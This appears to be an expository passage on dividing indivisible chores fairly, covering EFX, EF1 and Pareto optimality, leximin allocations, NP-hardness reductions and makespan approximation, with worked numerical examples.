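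Two agents always have an EFX allocation, since leximin finds one after normalisation. Whether three agents always have one is still unknown. *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (Zhang, 2026) proves that they do when there are up to eight chores, building on an earlier result for up to six. For seven chores, Zhang wrote the statement "no allocation is EFX" as a system of conditions on the 21 costs, with one condition for each of the 2,187 allocations. Two automated solvers found that no costs satisfy them all. The system for eight chores was too slow to solve directly, so Zhang used the solvers only for instances in which no two agents share a least costly chore. For the other instances, Zhang removed the shared chore, applied the seven-chore result and then put the chore back.

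### What leximin picks when EFX is impossible

A leximin allocation of the thirteen chores looks like this:

| | Bundle | Cost | Cost without her lightest chore | Cheapest other bundle, by her costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | five B, two C | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Agent 2 | one A | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Agent 3 | one A, two C | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Agent 4 | one A, one C | 21 | 20 | 20 |

This allocation is leximin. Anyone with two A chores would bear at least 40, so three agents must have one each. Suppose again that agent 1 has none. If nobody bore more than 21, agent 2 could take at most one B chore, and agents 3 and 4 could take at most one C chore each. That would leave agent 1 with at least four B and three C chores, at a cost of at least 25, so the highest cost must be at least 22.

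If no agent's cost exceeds 22, agents 3 and 4 can take at most two C chores each. If both take two, the sorted costs begin (22, 22). If they take three in total, the sorted costs begin (22, 21), which is better. Agent 1 then takes the other two C chores, and the best division of the B chores gives her all five. If agents 3 and 4 took only two C chores in total, agent 1's three would cost her 21. She could then take at most one B chore, so agent 2's cost would be at least 24.

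The allocation satisfies EF1 and EQ1, since each A-holder would bear at most 2 after dropping her A chore. It fails EFX in only one comparison, where agent 3 would bear 21 after dropping a C chore but 20 with agent 2's bundle. Every allocation in this instance fails EFX in at least one comparison, and each failure is by at least 1 because all costs are whole numbers. The leximin allocation therefore minimizes both the number and the size of EFX failures.

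The leximin allocation does not minimize the total cost. Giving agents 3 and 4 two C chores each, and agent 1 the remaining C chore and all the B chores, would result in costs of 12, 20, 22 and 22, reducing the total from 82 to 76. The leximin rule excludes this allocation because agent 4's cost would rise from 21 to 22, even though agent 1's would fall by 7.

### EFX and efficiency

Even where EFX allocations exist, all of them can be wasteful. *EFX for Additive Chores* proves this for any number of agents from four upwards, with only two cost levels, both positive. One instance with four agents has nine chores:

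| | Each of 3 A chores | Each of 3 B chores | Each of 3 C chores | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 27 |

One EFX allocation gives agents 1 and 2 an A and a B chore each, agent 3 an A and a C chore, and agent 4 one B and two C chores. Their costs are 5, 5, 5 and 6. Agent 4 has a B chore that would cost agent 2 much less. If agent 2 traded her A chore for that B chore, her cost would fall from 5 to 2 and agent 4's would stay at 6.

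Every EFX allocation of these chores has the same weakness. The proof first shows that each agent must have at least one chore that costs her 4. If an agent had only that chore, EFX would allow each of the others at most one chore besides one that costs her 4. That would assign at most seven of the nine chores, so every agent has at least two chores and bears at least 5. Some agent has at least three chores and bears at least 6. Whoever she is, there is an allocation in which she bears 6, two others bear 5 and the fourth bears only 2, which leaves nobody worse off and the fourth agent better off.

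No Pareto optimal rule, including leximin, can satisfy EFX in this instance. The swap in the example makes nobody worse off, so EFX is hard to defend as an absolute requirement.

### EF1 and efficiency

*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* proves that every instance with additive costs has an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, such as instances with two or three agents or with costs that take two values.

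The proof uses weights and prices. Give each agent i a positive weight wᵢ, and assign every chore x to an agent for whom wᵢcᵢ(x) is lowest. This minimises the weighted total cost, so nobody can gain without somebody else losing, even if people could split chores. Call the lowest value of wᵢcᵢ(x) the price p(x) of the chore, and write p(S) for the total price of a bundle S. Every chore that agent i does has a price equal to wᵢcᵢ(x), and every other chore has a price no higher than that. So

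wᵢcᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) = p(Aᵢ∖{x}) and p(Aₖ) ≤ wᵢcᵢ(Aₖ).

If the price of i's bundle without x is at most the price of k's bundle, these relations give cᵢ(Aᵢ∖{x}) ≤ cᵢ(Aₖ), which is the EF1 condition. So it is enough to find weights that make the bundle prices nearly equal.

A higher weight makes an agent's costs count for more, so she tends to get fewer chores. The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, shows that there are weights such that, for each agent, at least one of the allocations with the lowest weighted cost gives her a bundle whose price is no higher than anyone else's. Different agents may need different allocations, so the proof changes the costs very slightly to remove coincidences among them, then uses a step-by-step procedure to find one allocation that is EF1 for everybody. If the changes are small enough, that allocation is also EF1 and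 Pareto optimal for the original costs.

So when leximin fails EF1 with three or more agents, another Pareto optimal allocation always satisfies it. That allocation is not necessarily preferable. In the instance with ten errands and an extra chore, leximin gives agent 1 all ten errands at a total cost of 10. To satisfy EF1, each of the other two agents must take at least three errands, at a cost of 1,000 per errand. The EF1 allocation that minimizes the highest cost to any agent gives agent 1 four errands and the others three each, and it is Pareto optimal. One of the others also does the extra chore, so the highest cost rises from 10 to 3,001. Anyone who thinks these costs measure real hardship has a good reason to prefer the leximin allocation, despite agent 1's envy.

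### Which combinations exist, and which leximin delivers

These answers apply when costs are additive and normalised, and when only costly chores are removed in EFX and EQX. "Not always" means that leximin fails in some instances.

| Properties | Does such an allocation always exist? | Does leximin deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| DEQX and PO | Yes | Yes |
| EQ1 and PO | Yes | Not always, even with two agents |
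| EQX and PO | No, even with two agents | Not always, even with two agents |
| PROP1 and PO | Yes | Yes with up to four agents, not always with more |
| EF1 and PO | Yes | Yes with two agents, not always with more |
| EF1 and EQ1 | Yes with two agents, no with three or more | Not always, even with two agents |
| EF1, EQ1 and PO | No with three or more agents | Not always, even with two agents |
| EFX | Yes with two agents, unsettled with three, no with four or more | Yes with two agents, not always with more |
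| EFX and PO | Yes with two agents, no with four or more | Yes with two agents, not always with more |
| EFX and EQX | No, even with two agents | Not always, even with two agents |
| EFX, EQX and PO, if each chore costs each agent either a common amount or zero | Yes | Yes |

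## Why computing a leximin allocation is hard

A leximin allocation satisfies DEQX and Pareto optimality for any number of agents, but it can be hard to find. Five agents with forty chores have about 10²⁸ possible allocations, far too many to check one by one. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

The evidence comes from NP-hardness. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions they can check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which would mean that P equals NP.

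The hardness results below hold unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect but nobody has ruled out. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that problem as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP, which is still open.

### Two agents with identical costs

The Partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. It becomes a chore problem with two agents when each number is treated as a chore with that disutility for both of them. The numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 add up to 30, and the leximin allocation gives one agent the 8 and the 7 and the other agent the rest, so each has a total disutility of 15. The numbers 10, 8, 6, 3 and 3 also add up to 30, but the totals under leximin are 16 and 14. No equal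 split exists in this case, because it would have been the leximin allocation.

Anyone with a fast leximin algorithm could therefore solve Partition by checking whether it gives the two agents equal costs. Partition is NP-hard, so computing a leximin allocation is too. *Efficient Almost-Egalitarian Allocation of Goods and Bads* (Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi, 2023) cites the same reduction for the simpler task of minimising only the highest cost. Scaling every agent's costs to the same total doesn't make the problem easier, because the agents in the reduction are identical and so already have equal totals.

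The later steps of leximin can be just as hard as the first. Adding a third agent with the same costs and a chore that costs everyone 31 makes the first step trivial. One agent must do that chore, so the lowest possible highest cost is 31. The other two agents then divide the original five chores, and minimising the second-highest cost solves Partition.

Partition is a special case of Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers add up to a given target. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes an algorithm that solves Subset Sum for m numbers in O(2^(0.49m)) time. This is much faster than trying all 2ᵐ subsets, but the bound still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 900 for every twenty extra numbers.

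### Many agents and strong NP-hardness

With more agents, leximin solves a harder problem called 3-Partition. This asks whether 3r whole numbers split into r groups with equal sums. Suppose three agents with identical costs must divide nine chores:

| Costs of the nine chores | Total | Leximin costs | Equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 60 | 20, 20, 20 | Yes |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9 | 60 | 21, 20, 19 | No |

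In the first row, one agent takes 6, 6 and 8, and each of the others takes 6, 7 and 7. In the second row, whoever does the chore that costs 9 cannot have a total of exactly 20, because one more chore brings her to at most 16 and two more bring her to at least 21.

Partition is hard only when its numbers are large. 3-Partition is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when no number is larger than some fixed power of how many numbers there are. Freeman and colleagues use 3-Partition to show that deciding whether an equitable allocation of chores exists is strongly NP-hard, even for agents with identical costs. Leximin finds such an allocation whenever one exists, so computing a leximin allocation is also strongly NP-hard.

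Some NP-hard problems have pseudo-polynomial algorithms, which are slow only when the numbers are large. No such algorithm can compute leximin for an arbitrary number of agents unless P equals NP, because it would solve 3-Partition instances with small numbers in polynomial time, and those instances are already NP-hard. Asking people to rate chores from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 1,000 does not remove the difficulty for a large group.

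A group could look for an allocation that is both EQX and Pareto optimal instead of a leximin one, but Freeman and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is also strongly NP-hard, even with positive, normalised costs. A small case of their construction has four agents and fourteen chores. The nine main chores come from a 3-Partition problem and have costs of 12, 12, 12, 12, 14, 14, 14, 14 and 16.

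| | Nine main chores | Her own signature chore | Each other signature chore | D₁ | D₂ | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 120 in total | 1 | 124 | 124 | 124 | 617 |
| Agent 4 | 48 each | none | 48 | 1 | 40 | 617 |

There are three signature chores, one for each of the first three agents. In an allocation that is EQX and Pareto optimal:

1. Everyone has at least one chore. Otherwise somebody else would have five or more and would still bear a positive cost after dropping one, while the idle agent bears nothing.
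2. Each of the first three agents does her own signature chore, and agent 4 does D₁. If someone else did one of these chores, the agent who finds it easy could take it in exchange for a chore of her own, which would help her and hurt nobody.
3. Agent 4 does D₂. If agent 1 did it, she would bear at least 124 after dropping her signature chore, while agent 2 could bear at most 121.
4. Agent 4 still bears at least 40 after dropping D₁, so EQX requires each of the others to bear at least 40. Their signature chores cost them only 1 and the main chores have even costs, so each must do main chores that cost at least 40.

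The main chores cost 120 in total, so the three agents must split them into groups of exactly 40, which solves the 3-Partition problem. Conversely, any such split gives all four agents a cost of 41, and the allocation is envy-free. The problem therefore remains strongly NP-hard when EF, EFX or EF1 is also required. An allocation that is both EQ1 and Pareto optimal is easier to find, since a market-based procedure does so in pseudo-polynomial time.

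### Keeping track of reachable costs

When the number of agents, n, is fixed and the costs are whole numbers, a dynamic programme computes a leximin allocation in pseudo-polynomial time. It takes the chores one at a time and keeps a list of the possible cost vectors so far, where each vector has one entry per agent. For each new chore x, it makes n new vectors from each vector on the list, the i-th by adding cᵢ(x) to agent i's entry. Many allocations produce the same vector, which the programme stores only once.

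The programme can also discard a vector if another one is at least as low for every agent. Whatever happens to the remaining chores will add the same amounts to both, so the worse vector can never catch up. With the chores P, Q and R, which cost agent 1 1, 10 and 10 and agent 2 17, 2 and 2, the list develops like this:

| Chores so far | Vectors kept | Vectors discarded |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0), (0, 17) | none |
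| P, Q | (11, 0), (1, 2), (0, 19) | (10, 17) |
| P, Q, R | (21, 0), (11, 2), (1, 4), (0, 21) | (10, 19) |

The best vector in the last row under the leximin comparison is (1, 4). The programme can recover the allocation that produces it by recording which agent took each chore.

Let C be the largest total that any agent assigns to all the chores. Each agent's cost is a whole number from 0 to C. For each combination of costs to the first n − 1 agents, the programme needs to keep only the lowest cost to the last one. The list therefore never has more than (C + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ vectors, and the whole computation takes at most about

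m · n · (C + 1)ⁿ⁻¹

updates. For a fixed n, this is polynomial in m and C.

If five agents each distribute 100 points over twenty chores, the bound is about 10 billion updates, compared with 95 trillion allocations. With 1,000 points each, the bound rises to about 100 trillion, so it no longer guarantees less work than checking every allocation. But the list can be much shorter than the bound. In the instance with P and a hundred identical small chores, two agents can divide the chores in 2¹⁰¹ ways, but these produce only 202 different cost vectors.

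The running time of other algorithms depends on the largest cost of a single chore, p, instead of the total cost, C. *Fast Makespan Minimization via Short ILPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that minimises the higher of two agents' costs in about p⁶ · m steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dynamic programme takes about m · C steps for two agents, and C can be as large as m · p. The newer bound is therefore better only when m exceeds roughly p⁵. If the largest chore cost is 5, this requires more than about 3,125 chores.

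### The first step as a scheduling problem

Scheduling researchers worked on leximin's first step, minimizing the highest cost, long before anyone studied leximin for chores. Machines correspond to agents and jobs to chores, as in the game that Andelman and colleagues study. The highest cost is then the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. The machines are "unrelated" when a job that is quick on one can be slow on another.

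An α-approximation algorithm for this problem runs in polynomial time and returns an allocation whose highest cost is at most α times the lowest possible one. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos published a 2-approximation in 1990. It works in three steps:

1. **Guess a bound.** Choose a target h for the highest cost, and forbid any agent to do a chore that would cost her more than h by itself.

2. **Solve a linear programme.** Suppose that agents can share chores, and let fᵢₓ be the fraction of chore x that agent i does. Look for fractions that are not negative, equal 0 for the forbidden pairs, and satisfy

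 Σᵢ fᵢₓ = 1 for every chore x, and Σₓ cᵢ(x) fᵢₓ ≤ h for every agent i.

Computers can solve such systems in polynomial time. If there is no solution, h is too low. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the lowest h that has a solution. Now take the allocation of whole chores that makes the highest cost as low as possible. It solves the system when h equals its highest cost, so the lowest h is at most that cost.

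3. **Round the fractions.** Each agent keeps the chores that she does entirely. For the shared chores, find an agent who shares only one, give it to her whole, and set both aside. Repeat this for as long as such an agent exists. Any shared chores that remain form closed loops, in which each agent shares two chores and each chore has two agents. Go round each loop and give every chore to the next agent.

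The rounding works because the linear programme has a solution with few shared chores. The system has m equations for the chores and n limits for the agents, so a corner of the solution set has at most m + n positive fractions. If we link each agent to each chore she partly does, every connected piece of the resulting graph has at most one loop. The rounding can therefore give each agent at most one chore that she had only shared. Her other chores add at most h to her burden, and the extra one adds at most h because of the ban in the first step, so her total burden is at most 2h.

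In an example with two agents, chores S, T and U have costs of 10, 10 and 11 for agent 1 and 11, 11 and 9 for agent 2. If chores can be split, the lowest cap h on each agent's cost is about 14.8, with agent 1 doing S and 10/21 of T and agent 2 doing U and the rest of T. Rounding then gives all of T to one agent. The costs to agents 1 and 2 are 20 and 9 if agent 1 gets T, or 10 and 20 if agent 2 does. Both allocations have the lowest highest cost possible with whole chores, but only the first is leximin, because its other cost is 9 rather than 10. The rounding does not favour it over the second.

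The largest cost any agent bears after rounding can also be nearly twice the minimum possible. Suppose ten agents with identical costs have one chore that costs 10 and ninety that cost 1. If one agent takes the heavy chore and each of the others takes ten light ones, everyone bears a cost of 10. The linear programme has another solution, in which everyone does a tenth of the heavy chore and nine light ones. Rounding gives the whole heavy chore to one agent, who then bears 19 while the others bear 9.

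For a fixed number of agents, polynomial-time algorithms can come as close to the optimum as one likes. One approach classes a chore as heavy for an agent if its burden on her is more than ε times the target. Nobody can do more than 1/ε heavy chores within the target, so the algorithm tries every way of assigning them. It then assigns the light chores by rounding the linear programme's solution, which adds at most ε times the target. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos, 2026) gives a running time for this scheme that grows as (m + 1)^(n/ε). For three flatmates, twenty chores and a 10% margin, that is 21³⁰, or more than 10³⁹. The flatmates have only about 3.5 billion possible allocations, so the scheme is of no practical use to them.

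### The gap between 3/2 and 2

Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos also proved that getting within any factor below 3/2 is NP-hard. Their proof uses three-dimensional matching, which starts with three sets of equal size and a list of allowed triples, each with one element from every set. The question is whether some of the triples together use each element exactly once.

Suppose the sets are {a₁, a₂}, {b₁, b₂} and {c₁, c₂}, and there are three allowed triples. A version of the construction has one agent for each triple and one chore for each of b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂. Each of these chores costs an agent 1 if it belongs to her triple and 3 otherwise. The construction also has a blocking chore, which costs 2 for each of the two agents whose triples contain a₁.

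| | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ | Blocking chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (a₁, b₁, c₁) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 2 (a₁, b₂, c₁) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3 (a₂, b₂, c₂) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If nobody may bear more than 2, agent 1 or agent 2 must take the blocking chore and can do nothing else. The two remaining agents must do four chores between them, so each does both chores from her own triple. In this example, agent 2 takes the blocking chore, everyone bears 2, and the triples of agents 1 and 3 contain each element once. In larger instances, an element a that appears in k triples needs k − 1 blocking chores.

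When no such set of triples exists, somebody must bear a cost of at least 3, because all the costs are whole numbers. An algorithm that always kept the highest cost below 3/2 times the optimum would find a highest cost of 2 whenever that was possible, and so would solve the matching problem. The construction uses only the costs 1, 2 and 3, so leximin is hard for large groups even when people can choose from only three ratings.

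The best achievable approximation factor lies between 3/2 and 2, and this range has barely narrowed since 1990. In October 2026, Bruchhold, Mnich and colleagues (2026) reported in *Diverse Schedules for Makespan Minimization on Unrelated Machines* that nobody had found a factor strictly below 2 for the general problem. Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir (2026) described the same gap in November in *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines*. They credit Shchepin and Vakhania with a factor of 2 − 1/n for n machines, which approaches 2 as n grows.

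Better approximations are known for the "restricted assignment" case, where a job takes the same time on every machine that can run it. For chores, this means everyone able to do a task finds it equally burdensome. Svensson's *Santa Claus Schedules Jobs on Unrelated Machines* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the best makespan to within a factor of about 33/17, or 1.94, but does not produce a schedule. Jansen and Rohwedder later found schedules within a factor of about 11/6, or 1.83, in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. If each job also has at most two possible machines, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves 1.75, and the lower limit of 3/2 still applies.

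Most of the difficulty lies in assigning the large chores. Schieber and colleagues study algorithms that are given some correct information about an optimal schedule. An algorithm given the placement of every long job can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. If it is given only which machines run a long job, the approximation factor falls from 2 to √3, about 1.73. Giving it the optimal makespan doesn't help, because the known hardness proofs still apply. For example, a group that knew nobody needs to work more than 10 hours could still struggle to find a division that achieves this.

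### Why goods are harder to approximate

With goods, leximin satisfies a stronger equality guarantee than with chores, but its first step is harder to approximate. That step, maximising the smallest value that anyone receives, is called the Santa Claus problem, with presents in place of jobs and children in place of machines. *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) gives the best known approximation factor as roughly m^ε for m goods, with a running time of m^(O(1/ε)). Choosing a smaller ε improves the factor but lengthens the running time, and for any fixed ε the factor grows without limit as m increases. Hardness proofs rule out only factors below 2, so the gap between the best known factor and the proven limit is much wider than for chores.

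Rounding explains much of the difference. With chores, it adds at most one chore to a bundle, and the ban in the first step limits how burdensome that chore can be. With goods, it can remove an agent's only item. Suppose ten children value each of nine toys at 10. If they could share toys, each could get a value of 9, but with whole toys at least one child gets nothing. Schieber and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that guarantees each agent at least the best possible smallest value minus the value of the largest single item. This guarantees nothing when that item is worth as much as the best possible smallest value.

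However, *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* notes that goods are much easier than chores in the special case where at most two agents can use each item but may value it differently. It also notes that several algorithms achieve a constant-factor approximation for goods in this case.

### What an approximation loses

An allocation whose highest cost is within a factor of 2 of the optimum does not necessarily have leximin's guarantees. The proofs of Pareto optimality and DEQX both rely on the fact that any violation would allow a leximin-better allocation, however small the improvement, but a 2-approximation rules out only allocations that would cut the highest cost by more than half.

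Here is an instance with two agents and four chores:

| | a | b | c | d | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Leximin gives a and b to agent 1 and c and d to agent 2, so each bears a cost of 4. Suppose instead that agent 1 does a, c and d, and agent 2 does only b. Their costs are then 8 and 3, so the highest cost is exactly twice the optimum. This allocation is not Pareto optimal, because swapping b and c would lower the costs to 7 and 2. It also fails DEQ1, and therefore DEQX, because giving agent 2 a copy of a would raise her cost only to 6, and a copy of c or d only to 5, all below 8.

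A better approximation factor would not solve the problem, because even the lowest possible highest cost is not enough. In the flat where Anna, Ben and Carla all bear 10 for the drains, cooking costs Ben 1 and Carla 6, and ironing costs Ben 6 and Carla 1. Suppose Anna always does the drains:

| Ben does | Carla does | Costs to Anna, Ben and Carla | PO | DEQX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Ironing | 10, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
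| Ironing | Cooking | 10, 6, 6 | No | Yes |
| Cooking, ironing | nothing | 10, 7, 0 | Yes | No |

An algorithm that minimises only the highest cost could return any of these.

Pareto optimality alone is easy to preserve. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi start with a fractional allocation that minimises the highest cost, then solve a second linear programme that lowers the total cost without making anyone worse off. After removing any loops, they round the allocation by a method like the one above. The result is fractionally Pareto optimal because rounding moves each chore only among agents who already shared it, which leaves a suitably weighted total cost unchanged. Rounding raises each agent's cost by at most the cost of one chore.

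However, a single chore can add a large cost. Suppose chore x costs agent 1 10 and agent 2 99, while chore y costs agent 1 90 and agent 2 1. Leximin gives x to agent 1 and y to agent 2, for costs of 10 and 1. In the best fractional allocation, agent 2 does y and about a twelfth of x. The rounding may then give her all of x, leaving her with a cost of 100 and agent 1 with none. This allocation is still fractionally Pareto optimal, but the highest cost is ten times what it could be, and DEQX fails because x would cost agent 1 only 10. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos avoid this outcome by forbidding agent 2 to do any of x.

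Local improvements can restore both guarantees. The process starts with an allocation from the 2-approximation and changes it whenever moving one chore would fix a DEQX violation, or some reallocation would help at least one agent and hurt none. Each change gives a leximin-better allocation, so no allocation repeats and the highest cost never rises. The process therefore stops at an allocation that is DEQX, Pareto optimal and still within a factor of 2. With a, b, c and d, swapping b and c and then moving d to agent 2 gives the leximin allocation. With S, T and U, the process can stop at costs of 10 and 20, even though costs of 20 and 9 are leximin-better.

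The argument does not set a polynomial limit on the number of changes, and finding a Pareto improvement may mean searching through exchanges of many chores at once. Freeman and colleagues left open how hard it is to compute a DEQX allocation, with or without Pareto optimality. They proved that finding a Pareto optimal allocation that satisfies DEQX⁰, the stricter variant that also covers zero-cost chores, is NP-hard. When agents have identical costs, DEQX and Pareto optimality are easy to achieve together, because every allocation is Pareto optimal and a simple greedy procedure satisfies EQX, which is then the same as DEQX. Reductions from Partition and 3-Partition show that computing a leximin allocation is still hard in these instances, so a group that cares only about the two guarantees would have no reason to compute one.

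## Computing leximin exactly, and the cases where it is easy

Computing a leximin allocation is NP-hard, but many instances are easier than the worst case. A general-purpose solver can find an exact leximin allocation by searching systematically and skipping allocations that cannot be optimal. For some kinds of costs, a short procedure finds the allocation directly, without a solver.

### The integer programme

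Let zᵢₓ be 1 if agent i does chore x and 0 if she does not. Leximin's first step is then to minimise h subject to

Σᵢ zᵢₓ = 1 for every chore x, 
Σₓ cᵢ(x) zᵢₓ ≤ h for every agent i, 
zᵢₓ ∈ {0, 1}.

This is the standard textbook programme for minimising the makespan, as *Fast Makespan Minimization via Short ILPs* notes. It has one variable for each agent-chore pair, so five agents and twenty chores need 100 variables.

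Solvers usually begin by allowing chores to be split. Suppose chores P, Q and R have costs of 1, 10 and 10 for agent 1, and 17, 2 and 2 for agent 2. The highest cost is minimized when agent 1 does P and a quarter of Q and agent 2 does the rest, which gives each agent a cost of 3.5. Since all the costs are whole numbers, any allocation that doesn't split chores must have a highest cost of at least 4.

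The solver then branches on Q, the chore it split. If agent 1 does Q, her cost is at least 10. If agent 2 does Q, the best fractional solution splits R instead, and giving R to agent 2 as well produces costs of 1 and 4. The larger cost equals the lower limit of 4, so the solver can drop every other branch without exploring it.

### Why fixing the worst-off agent fails

The obvious way to continue is to fix the cost of any agent who must bear the highest cost, then minimise the highest cost among the others. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, which researchers have proposed independently many times. After each minimisation, the method tests whether each agent's cost could fall below the current limit while everyone else stays within it. It fixes the costs of the agents for whom this is impossible and repeats the process for the rest.

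With indivisible chores, there may be no agent whose cost the method can fix. For example, chores S, T and U might cost 10, 10 and 11 for agent 1, and 11, 11 and 9 for agent 2. The highest cost must be at least 20, and two allocations achieve this, one with costs of 20 and 9 for agents 1 and 2, and one with costs of 10 and 20. Each agent's cost is below 20 in one of these allocations, so the method can't fix either cost and stops making progress. Fixing agent 2's cost at 20 anyway would lead to costs of 10 and 20 instead of the leximin costs of 20 and 9. *Telecommunications Network Design and Max-Min Optimization Problem* (Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, 2004) gives a similar example with only two possible solutions.

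Trying every order of the agents, from most to least burdened, would find a leximin allocation, but there are 120 orders for five agents and more than 3.6 million for ten.

The method works for divisible chores because the agents can mix two allocations. If they did half of each allocation of S, T and U, their costs would be 15 and 14.5, so 20 would not be the lowest possible maximum cost. In general, if every agent could get below the limit in some solution, averaging those solutions would put them all below it at once. The limit would then not be the lowest possible, so at least one agent's cost must equal the limit in every solution.

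### Minimising the sum of the highest costs

The standard remedy avoids naming the worst-off agent. It first minimises the highest cost, then the sum of the two highest, then the sum of the three highest, and so on up to the total. Write

tₖ(A) = s₁(A) + … + sₖ(A)

for the sum of the k highest costs under allocation A. If the sorted lists of two allocations first differ at position k, their sums also first differ there, and by the same amount. Minimising t₁, t₂, …, tₙ in turn, keeping each minimum as a limit in the later steps, therefore gives a leximin allocation.

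Sums are easier to handle than single positions because a linear programme can express them without sorting. For any number r,

tₖ(A) ≤ k·r + Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ(Aᵢ) − r),

and the two sides are equal when r is the k-th highest cost. The inequality holds because r plus an agent's excess over r is at least her cost, and adding this up over the k most burdened agents gives at least tₖ(A). When r is the k-th highest cost, only those k agents can have an excess, so the right-hand side counts their costs exactly.

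Step k can therefore introduce a variable rₖ and an excess dₖᵢ for each agent, and

minimise k·rₖ + Σᵢ dₖᵢ

subject to dₖᵢ ≥ cᵢ(Aᵢ) − rₖ and dₖᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i, 
and j·rⱼ + Σᵢ dⱼᵢ ≤ tⱼ* for every earlier step j,

where tⱼ* is the minimum found at step j and cᵢ(Aᵢ) stands for Σₓ cᵢ(x) zᵢₓ. The conditions on the earlier excesses stay in place. Ogryczak and colleagues derive this formulation for maximising the smallest outcomes and show that it remains valid for discrete problems. Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2006), in *On Direct Methods for Lexicographic Min-Max Optimization*, treat the version that minimises the largest outcomes, which is the one for costs. The full formulation adds n² + n variables, or 30 for five agents, and none of them has to be 0 or 1.

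For P, Q and R, step 1 gives t₁* = 4. Step 2 keeps the highest cost at 4 or less, which leaves only the allocation with costs of 1 and 4. Setting r₂ = 1 gives excesses of 0 and 3, so t₂* = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The sorted costs are the differences between successive sums, 4 and 5 − 4 = 1. For S, T and U, step 1 gives 20 and leaves a tie. Step 2 breaks it by choosing costs of 20 and 9, which add up to 29, over costs of 10 and 20, which add up to 30.

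In the flat where Anna does the drains, the steps separate the other chores like this:

| Ben does | Carla does | Costs to Anna, Ben and Carla | Highest | Two highest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Ironing | 10, 1, 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Ironing | Cooking | 10, 6, 6 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Cooking, ironing | nothing | 10, 7, 0 | 10 | 17 | 17 |

The method of sums also works better with a slightly inaccurate solver, because it always ends. Hartman and colleagues consider two people who share one unit of a divisible good, where the right answer is half each. If the solver returns 0.49 instead of 0.5, each person could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so neither appears stuck and the method of fixing stuck agents may never end. If the costs are whole numbers, every tₖ* is too, so rounding also removes small numerical errors before they enter the next step.

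### Constraint programming

A constraint-programming solver keeps a list of possible values for each variable and uses the constraints to delete values that cannot be part of any solution. Bouveret and Lemaître, in *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*, compare several ways of using such a solver for leximin. They work with utilities, but the methods are the same for costs:

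- **Sorting.** Add a sorted copy of the agents' costs as extra variables, and minimise its entries one at a time.
- **Counting.** At step k, find the lowest number y such that at least n − k + 1 agents bear at most y, while keeping the conditions from earlier steps.
- **Repeated improvement.** Find any allocation, then demand one that is leximin-better, and continue until none exists.

For S, T and U, the counting method first finds that both agents can keep their costs within 20. It then finds the lowest limit that at least one of them can stay within, which is 9, and so selects the allocation with costs of 20 and 9. Like the method of sums, it does not require deciding in advance who will be worst off.

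An integer programme can count in the same way by using a 0-1 variable for each agent that exempts her from the limit y, with at most k − 1 exemptions at step k. This adds up to n² such variables, which are harder for a solver to handle than the continuous variables in the method of sums. A constraint solver can enforce the count directly. In tests on auctions where people bid for bundles of items, Bouveret and Lemaître found that counting was the fastest method overall and repeated improvement was much slower.

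The methods were also much faster when, at each step, the solver considered the highest remaining bid of the agent who was worst off so far.

### A single objective with huge numbers

A group could also try to replace the whole sequence with one objective, such as the sum of the agents' costs raised to a large power q. For any given instance some q is large enough, but it can be very large. Suppose that costs are whole numbers and the highest cost in the leximin allocation is H. A power q is certain to work if

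((H + 1)/H)^q > n,

because one agent with a cost higher by 1 then outweighs all the others together. With five agents and H = 200, this requires q = 323, and 200³²³ has 744 digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it would lose every difference below the first few places in the sorted list. Bouveret and Lemaître reject such objectives because the numbers soon become unreasonable as the range of possible values grows.

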